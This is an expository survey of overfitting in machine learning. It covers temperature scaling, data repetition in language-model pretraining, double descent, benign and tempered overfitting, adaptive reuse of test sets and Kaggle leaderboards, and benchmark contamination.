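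In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. During part of the training, the network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss rose.

Anyone who relies on a model's probabilities needs them to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. Guo and his colleagues sorted test predictions into 15 bands by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bands. For a standard 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the average difference was 16.5 percentage points, mostly from overconfidence. An old five-layer network made more mistakes, but its average difference was only 4.9 points. Calibration worsened with depth and width but improved with weight decay, even after further increases in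 weight decay had begun to reduce accuracy. The team did not claim to have shown what caused the miscalibration.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all of a trained network's scores by one number T, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. This undoes the enlargement in the table without changing any of the network's answers, and it cut the 16.5 points to 1.3. Such a large improvement from a single number suggests that much of the overfitting in test loss came from the scale of the scores.

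Ishida and his colleagues tried to prevent the problem during training. Besides a widening gap and a rising test loss, they identify a final stage in which the training loss approaches zero. Their method, "flooding", replaces the training loss L with |L − f| + f, where f is a small positive floor. Training proceeds as usual until the loss falls below the floor, where the slope changes sign and gradient descent pushes the loss back up. In the example, a floor of 0.0025 would hold k near 2. A network can still classify every training picture correctly under flooding, because the floor applies to the loss, not the error rate. Flooding improved test performance in their experiments, and on CIFAR-10 the test loss began to fall again after its initial rise. The right floor varies by task, so developers have to choose it using validation data.

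Temperature scaling is still in use, and *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes it as arguably the most common calibration method. The paper reports that T is usually above 1 because deep classifiers are still commonly overconfident. However, the mechanism in the table requires a model that already gets nearly all of its training examples right. A language model trained on a huge body of text once is far from that point, because it cannot predict most next words with certainty. Training on the same text many times brings it closer.

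### Language models that reread their training text

Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and developers have traditionally trained them on each text about once. That is becoming harder. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. They ask how best to train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power.

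The experiments used 200 million tokens of web text and models with between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each result came from a separate run, with the step size falling to zero by the end. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, repeating the text helped at first, but after enough epochs the validation loss rose while the training loss kept falling, which is overfitting in the stronger sense. Making the model larger did not help much. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, although its unusually wide and shallow design may have contributed.

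Much stronger weight decay removed this limit. The table gives the best settings they found, with the number of epochs restricted to powers of two.

| Parameters | Best epochs at weight decay 0.1 | Best weight decay | Best epochs at that weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 8 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, larger models always performed better, and training remained useful for twice as many epochs. The team estimated that the standard method would need 2.1 times as much text to match the regularised 1.4-billion model. Runs with strong weight decay looked worse for most of training and overtook the others only near the end, so a developer who judged them halfway through would have dropped the better method.

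Kim and colleagues improved results further with ensembles. They trained several models on the same text, with different starting weights and data orders, and averaged their scores. Using five 1.4-billion-parameter models together gave the same benefit as training on 3.75 times as much text. Large ensembles worked best when each model trained for about twice as many epochs as the best single model, with half the weight decay. Each model was then more overfitted than would be best if it were used alone, but averaging cancelled some of the models' separate errors.

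The best loss with the standard method was 3.75. Kim and colleagues extrapolate to 3.43 for an infinitely large regularised model and 3.17 for an infinite ensemble of such models, but no one can train either. Distillation, in which a new model learns partly from text that the old ones generate, gave a more practical result. An ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models had a loss of 3.32. A single model of the same size distilled from it reached 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best regularised model of that size.

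Later work has tried to predict when repetition becomes harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest formula that described the results well was

validation loss = loss expected if all tokens were new + P × (extra epochs) × (parameters / unique tokens)

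The model still learns something from a repeated token, which lowers the first term but raises the second. Eventually the second term grows faster than the first falls. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the coefficient P by about 70%.

Lovelace and colleagues also tested a more detailed version of the formula. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget, a rule that treats repeated tokens as new gives a 700-million-parameter model trained for 10 epochs, while their own rule gives a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for 3. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one. A perplexity of 17.7 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17.7 equally likely tokens each time.

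*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) located the turning point more directly, in models trained without weight decay. On one billion unique tokens, loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. Three models with 59 million parameters or fewer showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs. When the amount of text grew in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs stayed near four at every size for web text, but fell from about 3.1 to 2.5 for computer code. The second epoch was nearly always safe, with each repeated token worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new ones.

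The order of repetition mattered too. When Chai and Xiong showed a model each slice of the text several times in a row before moving on to the next, the loss on new text was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the repeats out. The gap in loss between new text and text already seen nearly vanished, so a developer who looked only at that gap would have preferred the much worse model.

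Some of the harm blamed on repeating training text came from weak regularisation. Several teams had reported that repetition harms diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, much less than ordinary ones. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using 257-million-parameter models and 100 million unique tokens. Validation loss was 3.88 for the ordinary model and 3.60 for the diffusion model. Strong weight decay lowered these to 3.42 and 3.48. The diffusion figure is an upper limit on the model's true loss, so the two are about equal. Also training the ordinary model on masked copies of the text lowered its loss by up to another 0.03, which the team estimates is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text.

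The largest of these models had a few billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, so the exact epoch counts may not apply to those systems. The counts are also for pretraining, and fine-tuning on long worked solutions may differ. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared more epochs with more unique examples, using the same amount of compute, and found that more epochs could be better even when more examples were available. The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, trained for two epochs on their fine-tuning set of over two million examples.

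## When a perfect fit to the training data does no harm

Large networks often reach zero training error and still predict well on new data, sometimes better than any smaller model that makes training errors. If overfitting means optimising a proxy too far, these networks ought to be the clearest case, since they have no training errors left and have reproduced any wrong labels in the training data too. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a standard textbook's verdict that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

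### One network, two kinds of labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 with a random one. They then trained standard networks on the scrambled set, with the same settings they used for the true labels. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, even though nothing connected the pictures with their labels any more, and training took only a small constant factor longer.

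The table shows their results without weight decay or other explicit regularisation. The first two networks are convolutional, a design suited to images. The other two are plain networks with one or three hidden layers. Guessing gives a test error of 90%.

| Network | Weights | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
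| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 0% | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

The experiment also worked on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. With the true labels and no regularisation, it fitted 99.5% of the training set and got 40.2% of the test photographs wrong. Random guessing would get 99.9% wrong.

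These results explain why worst-case bounds fail so badly for networks. A bound based only on the class of possible models is the same for true and random labels, so it must allow for the 90% error seen with random labels. The results also show that zero training error is a poor guide to test error. All four networks reach zero training error on the true labels, but their test errors range from 14% to 50%.

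Zhang and colleagues also tried randomising only some of the labels. The networks still fitted all the training labels, but test error rose gradually with the share of random labels, so they were learning the remaining pattern while memorising the rest. Regularisation helped but was not essential. Weight decay and random cropping together cut the small Inception network's test error from 14.3% to 11.0%. On ImageNet without regularisation, however, test accuracy peaked at 63.2% during training and fell to 59.8% by the end.

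### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues studied how the true loss changes as a model grows past the size needed to fit all its training data. They trained on 10,000 handwritten digits, using models that add up N fixed, randomly chosen wave patterns with adjustable coefficients. For small N, the test loss fell and then rose in the textbook U-shape. At N = 10,000, where the model could only just fit every training label, it classified new digits no better than guessing. Beyond this point, called the interpolation threshold, the test loss fell again and ended below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent and also found it in small neural networks and random forests.

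A toy case with ten data points shows why a model with just enough parameters to fit every training point can predict poorly on new data. The task is to predict a number y from a number x. A model with 4 parameters cannot pass through every point, but it fits a smooth curve near them. With 10 parameters, exactly one solution passes through all ten points, and its curve swings to extreme values elsewhere. With 10,000 parameters, countless solutions fit the points, and the training method finds one that is smooth between them. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) gives a similar example, in which gradient descent fits a polynomial of degree 1,000 to every training point and the curve stays close to the true one.

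At the threshold, fitting the labels leaves no freedom in choosing the model's weights. The directions in which the sample barely varies, which Advani and Saxe found so harmful, are also most common here, and the model can fit the noise along them only with enormous weights. With more parameters, it can fit the same noise with smaller weights. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with 4,000 random features instead of 40, the overall size of the coefficients, suitably scaled, fell from about 695 to 159.

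Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same peak in modern image and translation networks. They define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. This number depends on the network's size, the training time and the data. They hypothesise that increasing this complexity helps when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may hurt when the two are close.

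More data can therefore make a model worse. A network that comfortably fits 4,000 pairs of sentences may only just fit 18,000, and for some sizes of translation network the test loss was higher with the larger set. Wrong labels made the peaks in test error larger, but a peak also appeared on CIFAR-100 with its original labels, and in robust error under adversarial training. Averaging several networks helped a lot near the threshold, which is consistent with the explanation that each network is highly sensitive to its training sample. The hypothesis remains informal because Nakkiran and colleagues have no principled definition of "almost no error" and cannot predict how wide the harmful range will be.

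### Which perfect fit does training find?

Past the threshold, infinitely many settings of the weights bring the training loss to zero, and some of them make very poor predictions on new data. The loss alone doesn't determine which one training reaches, but the training method favours some over others. This preference is called implicit bias because nobody wrote it into the loss.

In linear regression, gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero, they always remain a combination of those inputs. When the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every label. Any other perfect fit equals this one plus a vector at right angles to all the training inputs, so its weight vector is longer. Gradient descent therefore finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as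 the minimum-norm solution.

With cross-entropy, gradient descent can keep increasing the scores forever, but the direction of the weights still converges. On a correctly classified example with a large score m, the loss is roughly e^(−m). Two examples with scores of 3 and 4 therefore have losses that differ by a factor of about 3. If all the scores become ten times larger, the factor becomes about 22,000, so nearly all of the gradient comes from the example closest to the boundary. Gradient descent gradually turns the boundary to increase its distance from the closest example, called the margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) credits Soudry and colleagues with the first proof, in 2018, that gradient descent maximises the margin in linear models. Later proofs for some neural networks show only that the limit satisfies necessary conditions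 for a maximum.

Other optimisers can converge to other solutions. According to *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026), gradient descent maximises the margin measured in the Euclidean norm, while an idealised form of Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, maximises it in the spectral norm. The spectral norm measures how far a matrix can stretch a vector. Two developers could therefore train the same network on the same data, bring the loss equally close to zero, and get different classifiers.

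A small norm does not by itself explain good predictions. Zhang and colleagues computed minimum-norm fits to a standard set of handwritten digits and got a test error of 1.2% with no regularisation. When they applied a wavelet transform to the images before fitting, the error fell to 0.6%, although the norm rose from about 220 to 390. The norm can help to choose between perfect fits to the same inputs, but here it did not help to choose the inputs.

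### Where the noise goes

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) work out when the minimum-norm solution can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. The noise does little harm if the solution spreads it over many directions in parameter space that barely affect predictions.

An invented case shows the effect. As in the earlier case of early stopping, there are 100 examples, noise of variance 1, and ten independent inputs of variance 1 that carry all of the signal. The builders then add useless inputs with a total variance of 10, however many they add, and train until the loss stops falling. The last four true losses are approximations.

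| Useless inputs | Training loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 70 | 0.20 | 5.2 |
| 90 | 0 | infinite |
| 110 | 0 | about 6 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.11 |

The model's expected true loss is infinite with 90 useless inputs, when it has exactly as many weights as examples. With 10,000 useless inputs, it fits every noisy label but predicts about as well as a regression on the ten useful inputs alone.

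No two examples have similar values across all 10,000 useless inputs, so the model can correct its answer on one training example by giving these inputs tiny weights matched to that example's values. A new example has unrelated values, so the contributions from these weights nearly cancel and add only about 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the true loss.

The useless inputs also act as a ridge penalty on the useful ones. The penalty equals the total variance of the useless inputs divided by the number of examples, here 10/100 = 0.1. The model therefore fits the strong directions about 90% of the way, nearly the same as with the explicit penalty of 0.1 in the earlier example.

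For the general result, let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal components. Two "effective ranks" measure how many weak directions remain after the k strongest:

- r_k = (s_(k+1) + s_(k+2) + …) / s_(k+1)
- R_k = (s_(k+1) + s_(k+2) + …)² / (s_(k+1)² + s_(k+2)² + …)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant multiple of n. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors and provided k* is a small enough fraction of n,

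extra true loss from fitting noise ≈ σ² × (k*/n + n/R_(k*))

The first term is the usual error from estimating the strong directions, and the second is the error from the noise fitted along the weak ones. In the last row of the table they are 10/100 and 100/10,000, which add up to 0.11.

They call a sequence of problems benign if three ratios approach zero as the sample grows: r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_(k*). The total variance must be small compared with the sample size, so that the signal survives, and there must be few strong directions and far more weak directions than examples. Suppose the example had 100,000 useless inputs with a variance of 0.01 each. Their total variance would be 1,000 and the built-in penalty 10. The noise would do almost no damage, but the model would fit only about 9% of the signal, and its true loss would be 1.83, compared with 2.00 for always predicting zero.

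These conditions are hard to meet if the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution, because the variances must then fall at almost exactly the slowest rate at which their sum is still finite. They are much easier to meet when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the sample size. Bartlett and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to deep networks, even in the simplified setting where a very wide network behaves like a linear model, because the theorem assumes the data have independent underlying components. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) proves similar results for norms other than the Euclidean one, and shows that for some of them benign overfitting can depend on whether the data are normally distributed.

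### Most networks pay something for fitting noise

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, argue that typical networks fall between harmless and disastrous. They classify a training method by what happens to its true loss as the number of noisy examples grows without limit:

- **Benign:** the true loss approaches the best achievable value.
- **Tempered:** it settles at a worse value, but one still better than guessing (for regression, a finite one).
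- **Catastrophic:** it grows without limit in regression, or becomes as bad as guessing in classification.

All three can occur in kernel regression, which is equivalent to linear regression on a very long, often infinite, list of derived inputs. If the variances of those inputs fall as 1/i^α, with α above 1, and there is no ridge penalty, the true loss approaches ασ², where σ² is the best possible loss. For the widely used Laplace kernel on d-dimensional data, α is 1 + 1/d, so fitting the noise doubles the loss in one dimension and raises it by 10% in ten dimensions. The smoother Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically. Any fixed ridge penalty above zero makes the method benign. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, though the team's simulations agree with it.

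Mallinar and colleagues found that fully trained networks belong in the tempered class. They trained image networks to separate animals from vehicles after flipping some of the labels, and measured the error on correctly labelled test photographs. As the training set grew, the test error approached roughly the share of flipped labels, as it would for a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example. Networks whose training was stopped early came much closer to benign behaviour. In the earlier experiment by Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, large, deep networks hardly got worse while memorising 1,400 random labels, but the training set was fixed at 7,000 examples. Mallinar and colleagues studied what damage remains as the set keeps growing, although their own datasets were of moderate size at most.

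A model that fits its training data perfectly has to store the random part of the labels, but this noise need not affect its predictions on new inputs. To compare methods that fit perfectly, Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, measures how much the noise affects these predictions by "expressed information", the entropy of the prediction at a new input over random draws of the training sample. It is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction.

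The demonstration used 4,096 examples, each with one informative input and 16 irrelevant ones. On average, 15% of the labels were wrong. All five methods had a training error of about 0.1%.

| Method | Expressed information (bits) | Error above the best achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.1 points |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.5 points |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 6.4 points |
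| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 12.5 points |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 13.1 points |

Nikolaou constructed the first method for the purpose. It returns the stored label if the exact input was in the training data, and otherwise takes a majority vote among training examples with the same informative value. The mutual-information bound on the generalisation gap cannot distinguish this method from the decision tree, because any method that fits these labels perfectly must store about 0.6 bits of noise per example, which keeps the bound above 45 percentage points.

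Expressed information can also help developers choose between models without extra labels. They can train each candidate separately on two halves of the data and favour the one whose two versions agree most often on new inputs. On 15 real datasets with added label noise, the accuracy gap between the chosen model and the best candidate was 60% smaller with this method than with a held-out set. The method can fail when candidates underfit, since two versions that always give the same answer also agree. It can also fail when one kind of label error is more common than another.

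### More training as a repair

Double descent can also happen during training. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. The test error fell, rose as the network came close to fitting the whole training set, and then fell again. In some settings it ended below its first minimum, so a developer who stopped at the first rise would have missed the better model. For medium-sized networks that could barely fit the data, the test error fell and then rose but did not fall again, so early stopping was the right choice.

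Grokking is a more extreme case. A small network learns part of a table of modular arithmetic, such as addition where the result wraps round at a prime number. It soon gets every training entry right but does little better than guessing on the rest. Many thousands of steps later, its test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. One common explanation is that the network first memorises the entries, then weight decay slowly moves it towards the general rule, which needs smaller weights.

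*Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) connects grokking to the theory of models that fit their training data exactly. It derives conditions under which the true loss drops sharply just as a model approaches an exact fit, and tests the predictions on simple networks and transformers. The conditions depend on the norm and on how few inputs matter. When they hold, the last small reduction in training loss improves generalisation the most, and stopping early would lose that improvement.

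### The match between method and data

Many of these explanations appeal to simplicity. Belkin and colleagues, for example, describe choosing the smoothest perfect fit as a form of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that the classical argument for simplicity does not support these appeals. Classical theory proves that a simple class of models has a small generalisation gap. The newer explanations call an individual model simple because it has a low norm or a short description, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects such properties to good predictions.

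The objection is strongest against general claims about norms, and the wavelet experiment supports it. The compression bounds described earlier connect one model's short description to its true loss, but only for a coding scheme fixed before training. They also do not explain why training should find a model that compresses well. Bartlett and colleagues proved a theorem about a particular low-norm solution, but it needs assumptions about the data. A low norm, like early stopping, helps only when the signal lies in the strong directions.

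The preference can also do harm when every label is correct, as in the linear problem that Ranade and Sahai (2026) study in *The Fourth Quadrant*. Suppose the signal has a variance of 100, there are 1,000 nuisance directions with a variance of 1 each, and the only training example has the label 1. Gradient descent from zero can produce only multiples of that example. The multiple that fits the label exactly has a test loss of 0.83, hardly better than the 1.00 from always predicting zero. The best multiple has a test loss of 0.09, but it predicts 10 for the training example, a squared error of 81. Most of the example is nuisance, so an exact fit gives the signal too little weight.

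The gap persists with more data. With 50,000 nuisance directions, the minimum-norm fit needs 500 examples to reach a test loss of 0.25, while the best combination of training inputs needs about 15. The setting is deliberately artificial, and Ranade and Sahai show that nonlinear methods can avoid the trade-off. They also find that a model can reach low error on random test inputs well before it reaches low sensitivity to adversarial changes.

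A perfect fit can therefore be harmless even when some labels are wrong, and it can do harm when every label is right. In the table of useless inputs, models with zero training loss have true losses from 1.11 to infinity, so no threshold for a safe training loss could separate them. The harm depends on how far the loss has fallen, but also on which minimiser training reaches and whether that minimiser suits the data. The description of overfitting as over-optimisation has to include all three factors.

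## Repeated use of the same test set

A test score is a fair estimate of how well a model will do on new data only if nothing about the model depends on the test examples. Suppose the builders of the digit classifier repeatedly change the step size or some other setting, check the score on their 1,000 test pictures, and keep the change if the score went up. The pictures never enter the training set, but each decision passes a little information about them into the model. After enough rounds, the builders are minimising the test error by hand, much as gradient descent minimises the training loss. The test score has become a second proxy objective that they can overfit, which researchers call adaptive overfitting. It can also happen across a whole field, when thousands of people work on one benchmark (a shared test for comparing models) and drop every idea that doesn't raise the score.

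### Fixed lists and adaptive choices

If the builders list all k candidate models before they see any test score, the finite-class bound applies and the margin of error grows only with √(ln k / n), where n is the number of test examples. One test set can therefore be used to evaluate a very large number of models. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculate that the 50,000 ImageNet validation images could be used to measure the accuracy of 257,397 models to within one percentage point each, with 95% probability, if the models were 75.6% accurate and nobody had consulted the images when choosing them.

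With adaptive choices, each candidate may depend on the scores of earlier ones. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on a competition with two possible labels that uses nothing but the reported scores:

1. Submit k random sets of labels.
2. Discard those that score below 50%.
3. For each example, submit the label that most of the remaining sets give it.

Each remaining set agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these advantages. The best of the thousand coin-tossing classifiers scored about 55% on 1,000 pictures. A vote among those that scored at least 50% would get about 71% on the same pictures, but only 50% on new ones. The vote's false gain grows roughly with √(k/n), much faster than √(ln k / n).

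The vote is only the 1,001st submission, and the finite-class margin for that many candidates is 7 points, yet its score is 21 points too high. The bound does not apply because it assumes a list of candidates fixed before any scores are seen, and the vote's members depend on the scores. To be sure of including the vote, a list fixed in advance would need a separate vote for every possible subset of the thousand classifiers. With 2^1000 such subsets, the margin is about 59 points.

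Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, work out how many examples an analyst needs to accurately estimate m averages over the distribution, such as the error rates of m classifiers.

| How the analyst chooses questions | How the system answers | Examples needed, up to constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| All in advance | Exact sample averages | log m |
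| Adaptively | Exact sample averages | m, in the worst case |
| Adaptively | Averages plus random noise | √m × (log m)^(3/2) |

The noise helps because it makes the answers differentially private, which means that replacing any single example would barely change the probability of any answer. An analyst who sees only such answers learns about the distribution but very little about the particular sample, and so cannot tailor a question to the sample's quirks. A much slower method can answer a number of questions almost exponential in the number of examples, but its running time grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later sharpened the link between privacy and generalisation and extended it to other kinds of question.

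In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes of pure noise and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, picked the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and predicted the label by a vote among them. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets, though its true accuracy was 50%. The held-out score did not reveal the overfitting because the analyst had used both sets to pick the attributes.

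Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set. If the training score and the held-out score are close, the program returns the training score, which the analyst already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with added noise. The analyst therefore learns about the held-out set mainly when a model has overfitted the training set. In the simulation, with a threshold of about four points, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery but still let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal. The threshold and noise were smaller than the proof requires, so its guarantee doesn't strictly cover this experiment.

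Blum and Hardt's simpler remedy for competitions, the Ladder, changes a team's displayed score only when a new submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. A score can improve by that much only a limited number of times, so even a long series of submissions reveals little about the hidden labels.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for about ten years. To measure the effect, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They drew 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 from the larger collection behind the original dataset, and 10,000 for ImageNet from Flickr, uploaded in a similar period to the originals. They reused the original labelling instructions, then tested models published over a decade.

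| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 110-layer ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | 152-layer ResNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

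Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' rankings hardly changed. Random sampling could explain a drop of only about one point.

The newest models tended to lose less accuracy than older ones. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drops, they should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning on the old images. Each point of accuracy gained on the original test corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues concede that they cannot exclude a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

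Harder images would produce this pattern. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, and the probability of a correct answer rises with skill minus difficulty along a cumulative normal curve. Making all images equally harder lowers a strong classifier's accuracy only slightly, because most images remain easy for it. A weaker classifier loses more because more images are borderline for it. In this model, a single shift of 0.45 standard deviations reproduces both the fall from 98.4% to 95.5% and the fall from 85.6% to 73.1%.

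The difficulty of a test also depends heavily on how its makers filter the images. For ImageNet, paid annotators had judged whether each image matched its label. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of images, and the sets differed in how often annotators agreed that an image matched its label. All the images had correct labels.

| Average share of annotators who accepted the label | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
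|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The main test set was the one with 73% agreement, because annotators had accepted the original images at a similar rate, 71%. But about ten annotators had judged each image, so the ratings were noisy, and the match was misleading. The original images had already passed a quality filter and the Flickr candidates had not, so when a candidate's rating matched an original's, luck was more likely to have raised the candidate's. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues had 40 new annotators judge each image. These annotators accepted 85.2% of the labels on the original images but only 80.7% on the new ones. The bias from selecting on noisy ratings explained most of the 11.7-point drop, leaving 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, unexplained.

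Recht and colleagues also tested a standard adversarially trained model on the new CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy fell about as much as expected from its score on the original test set, so adversarial training did not noticeably help with the slightly different photographs.

### The Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner experiment because it usually splits each test set at random into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking. The two parts should be equally difficult, so a consistent gap between the scores suggests adaptive overfitting. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing test sets leads to overfitting.

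*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, most had an average gap within two percentage points, and the gaps went in each direction about equally often. Five had larger gaps. One of these had a split that was not properly random, and the other four had very little independent test data. For example, one had only 90 public test examples, and another drew its data from seven people.

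Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top tenth of submissions, because the best submissions had adapted most to the public scores. In the four largest competitions, which had up to 35,247 submissions, the typical gap for this group was still no more than about one point. A more sensitive statistical test found more discrepancies than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. Some overfitting had probably occurred, but too little to change the competitions' conclusions.

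Individual teams can still hurt their final rank by tuning to the public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) concludes from its plots that contestants can easily overfit the public ranking, but half of those plots show the competitions with the largest gaps, so the plots do not represent the typical case.

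Researchers have suggested several reasons why reuse does so little damage. Contestants rarely exploit the scores as systematically as the voting attack does. Many ignore all but clear improvements, which, as Blum and Hardt point out, amounts to running the Ladder informally. Their models also tend to make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When models are this similar, choosing the one with the best score causes little overfitting to the test set.

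These reasons offer less protection against overfitting when the test set is small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. The ARC Prize, a competition on abstract reasoning puzzles, used 100 private tasks and had reported about 10,000 scores on them by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Even if contestants had fixed every entry in advance, the best of 10,000 scores could overstate true accuracy by an average of up to 21 percentage points under the finite-class formula.

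### Three causes of a misleading score

An image classifier normally trains on a fixed set of images that excludes the test images. A language model trains on a large part of the public web, which may include the test questions and their answers. This overlap between training and test data is called contamination. Contamination, selection on the test, and faults in the questions or marking are three separate problems.

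Suppose a model would correctly answer 70% of new, sound questions of a certain kind, and its developer reports its score on a 1,000-question test.

| What went wrong | Reported score | Score on a new test made the same way |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tried 27 equally good versions and reported the best | about 73% | 70% |
| The model had memorised the answers to 100 questions | 73% | 70% |
| The marking rejects every correct answer to 50 questions | 66.5% | 66.5% |
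| The marking has the same fault, but the model had memorised the 50 expected answers | 71.5% | 66.5% |

A longer test would shrink the false gain from selection, as it did for the guessers, but it would not shrink the gain from contamination if the model had memorised the same share of the answers. A new test exposes both problems. It does not expose faulty questions if its makers repeat the fault, so someone has to check the questions directly. Faulty marking inflates a score only when the model has learned which answers are marked as correct; otherwise it lowers the score.

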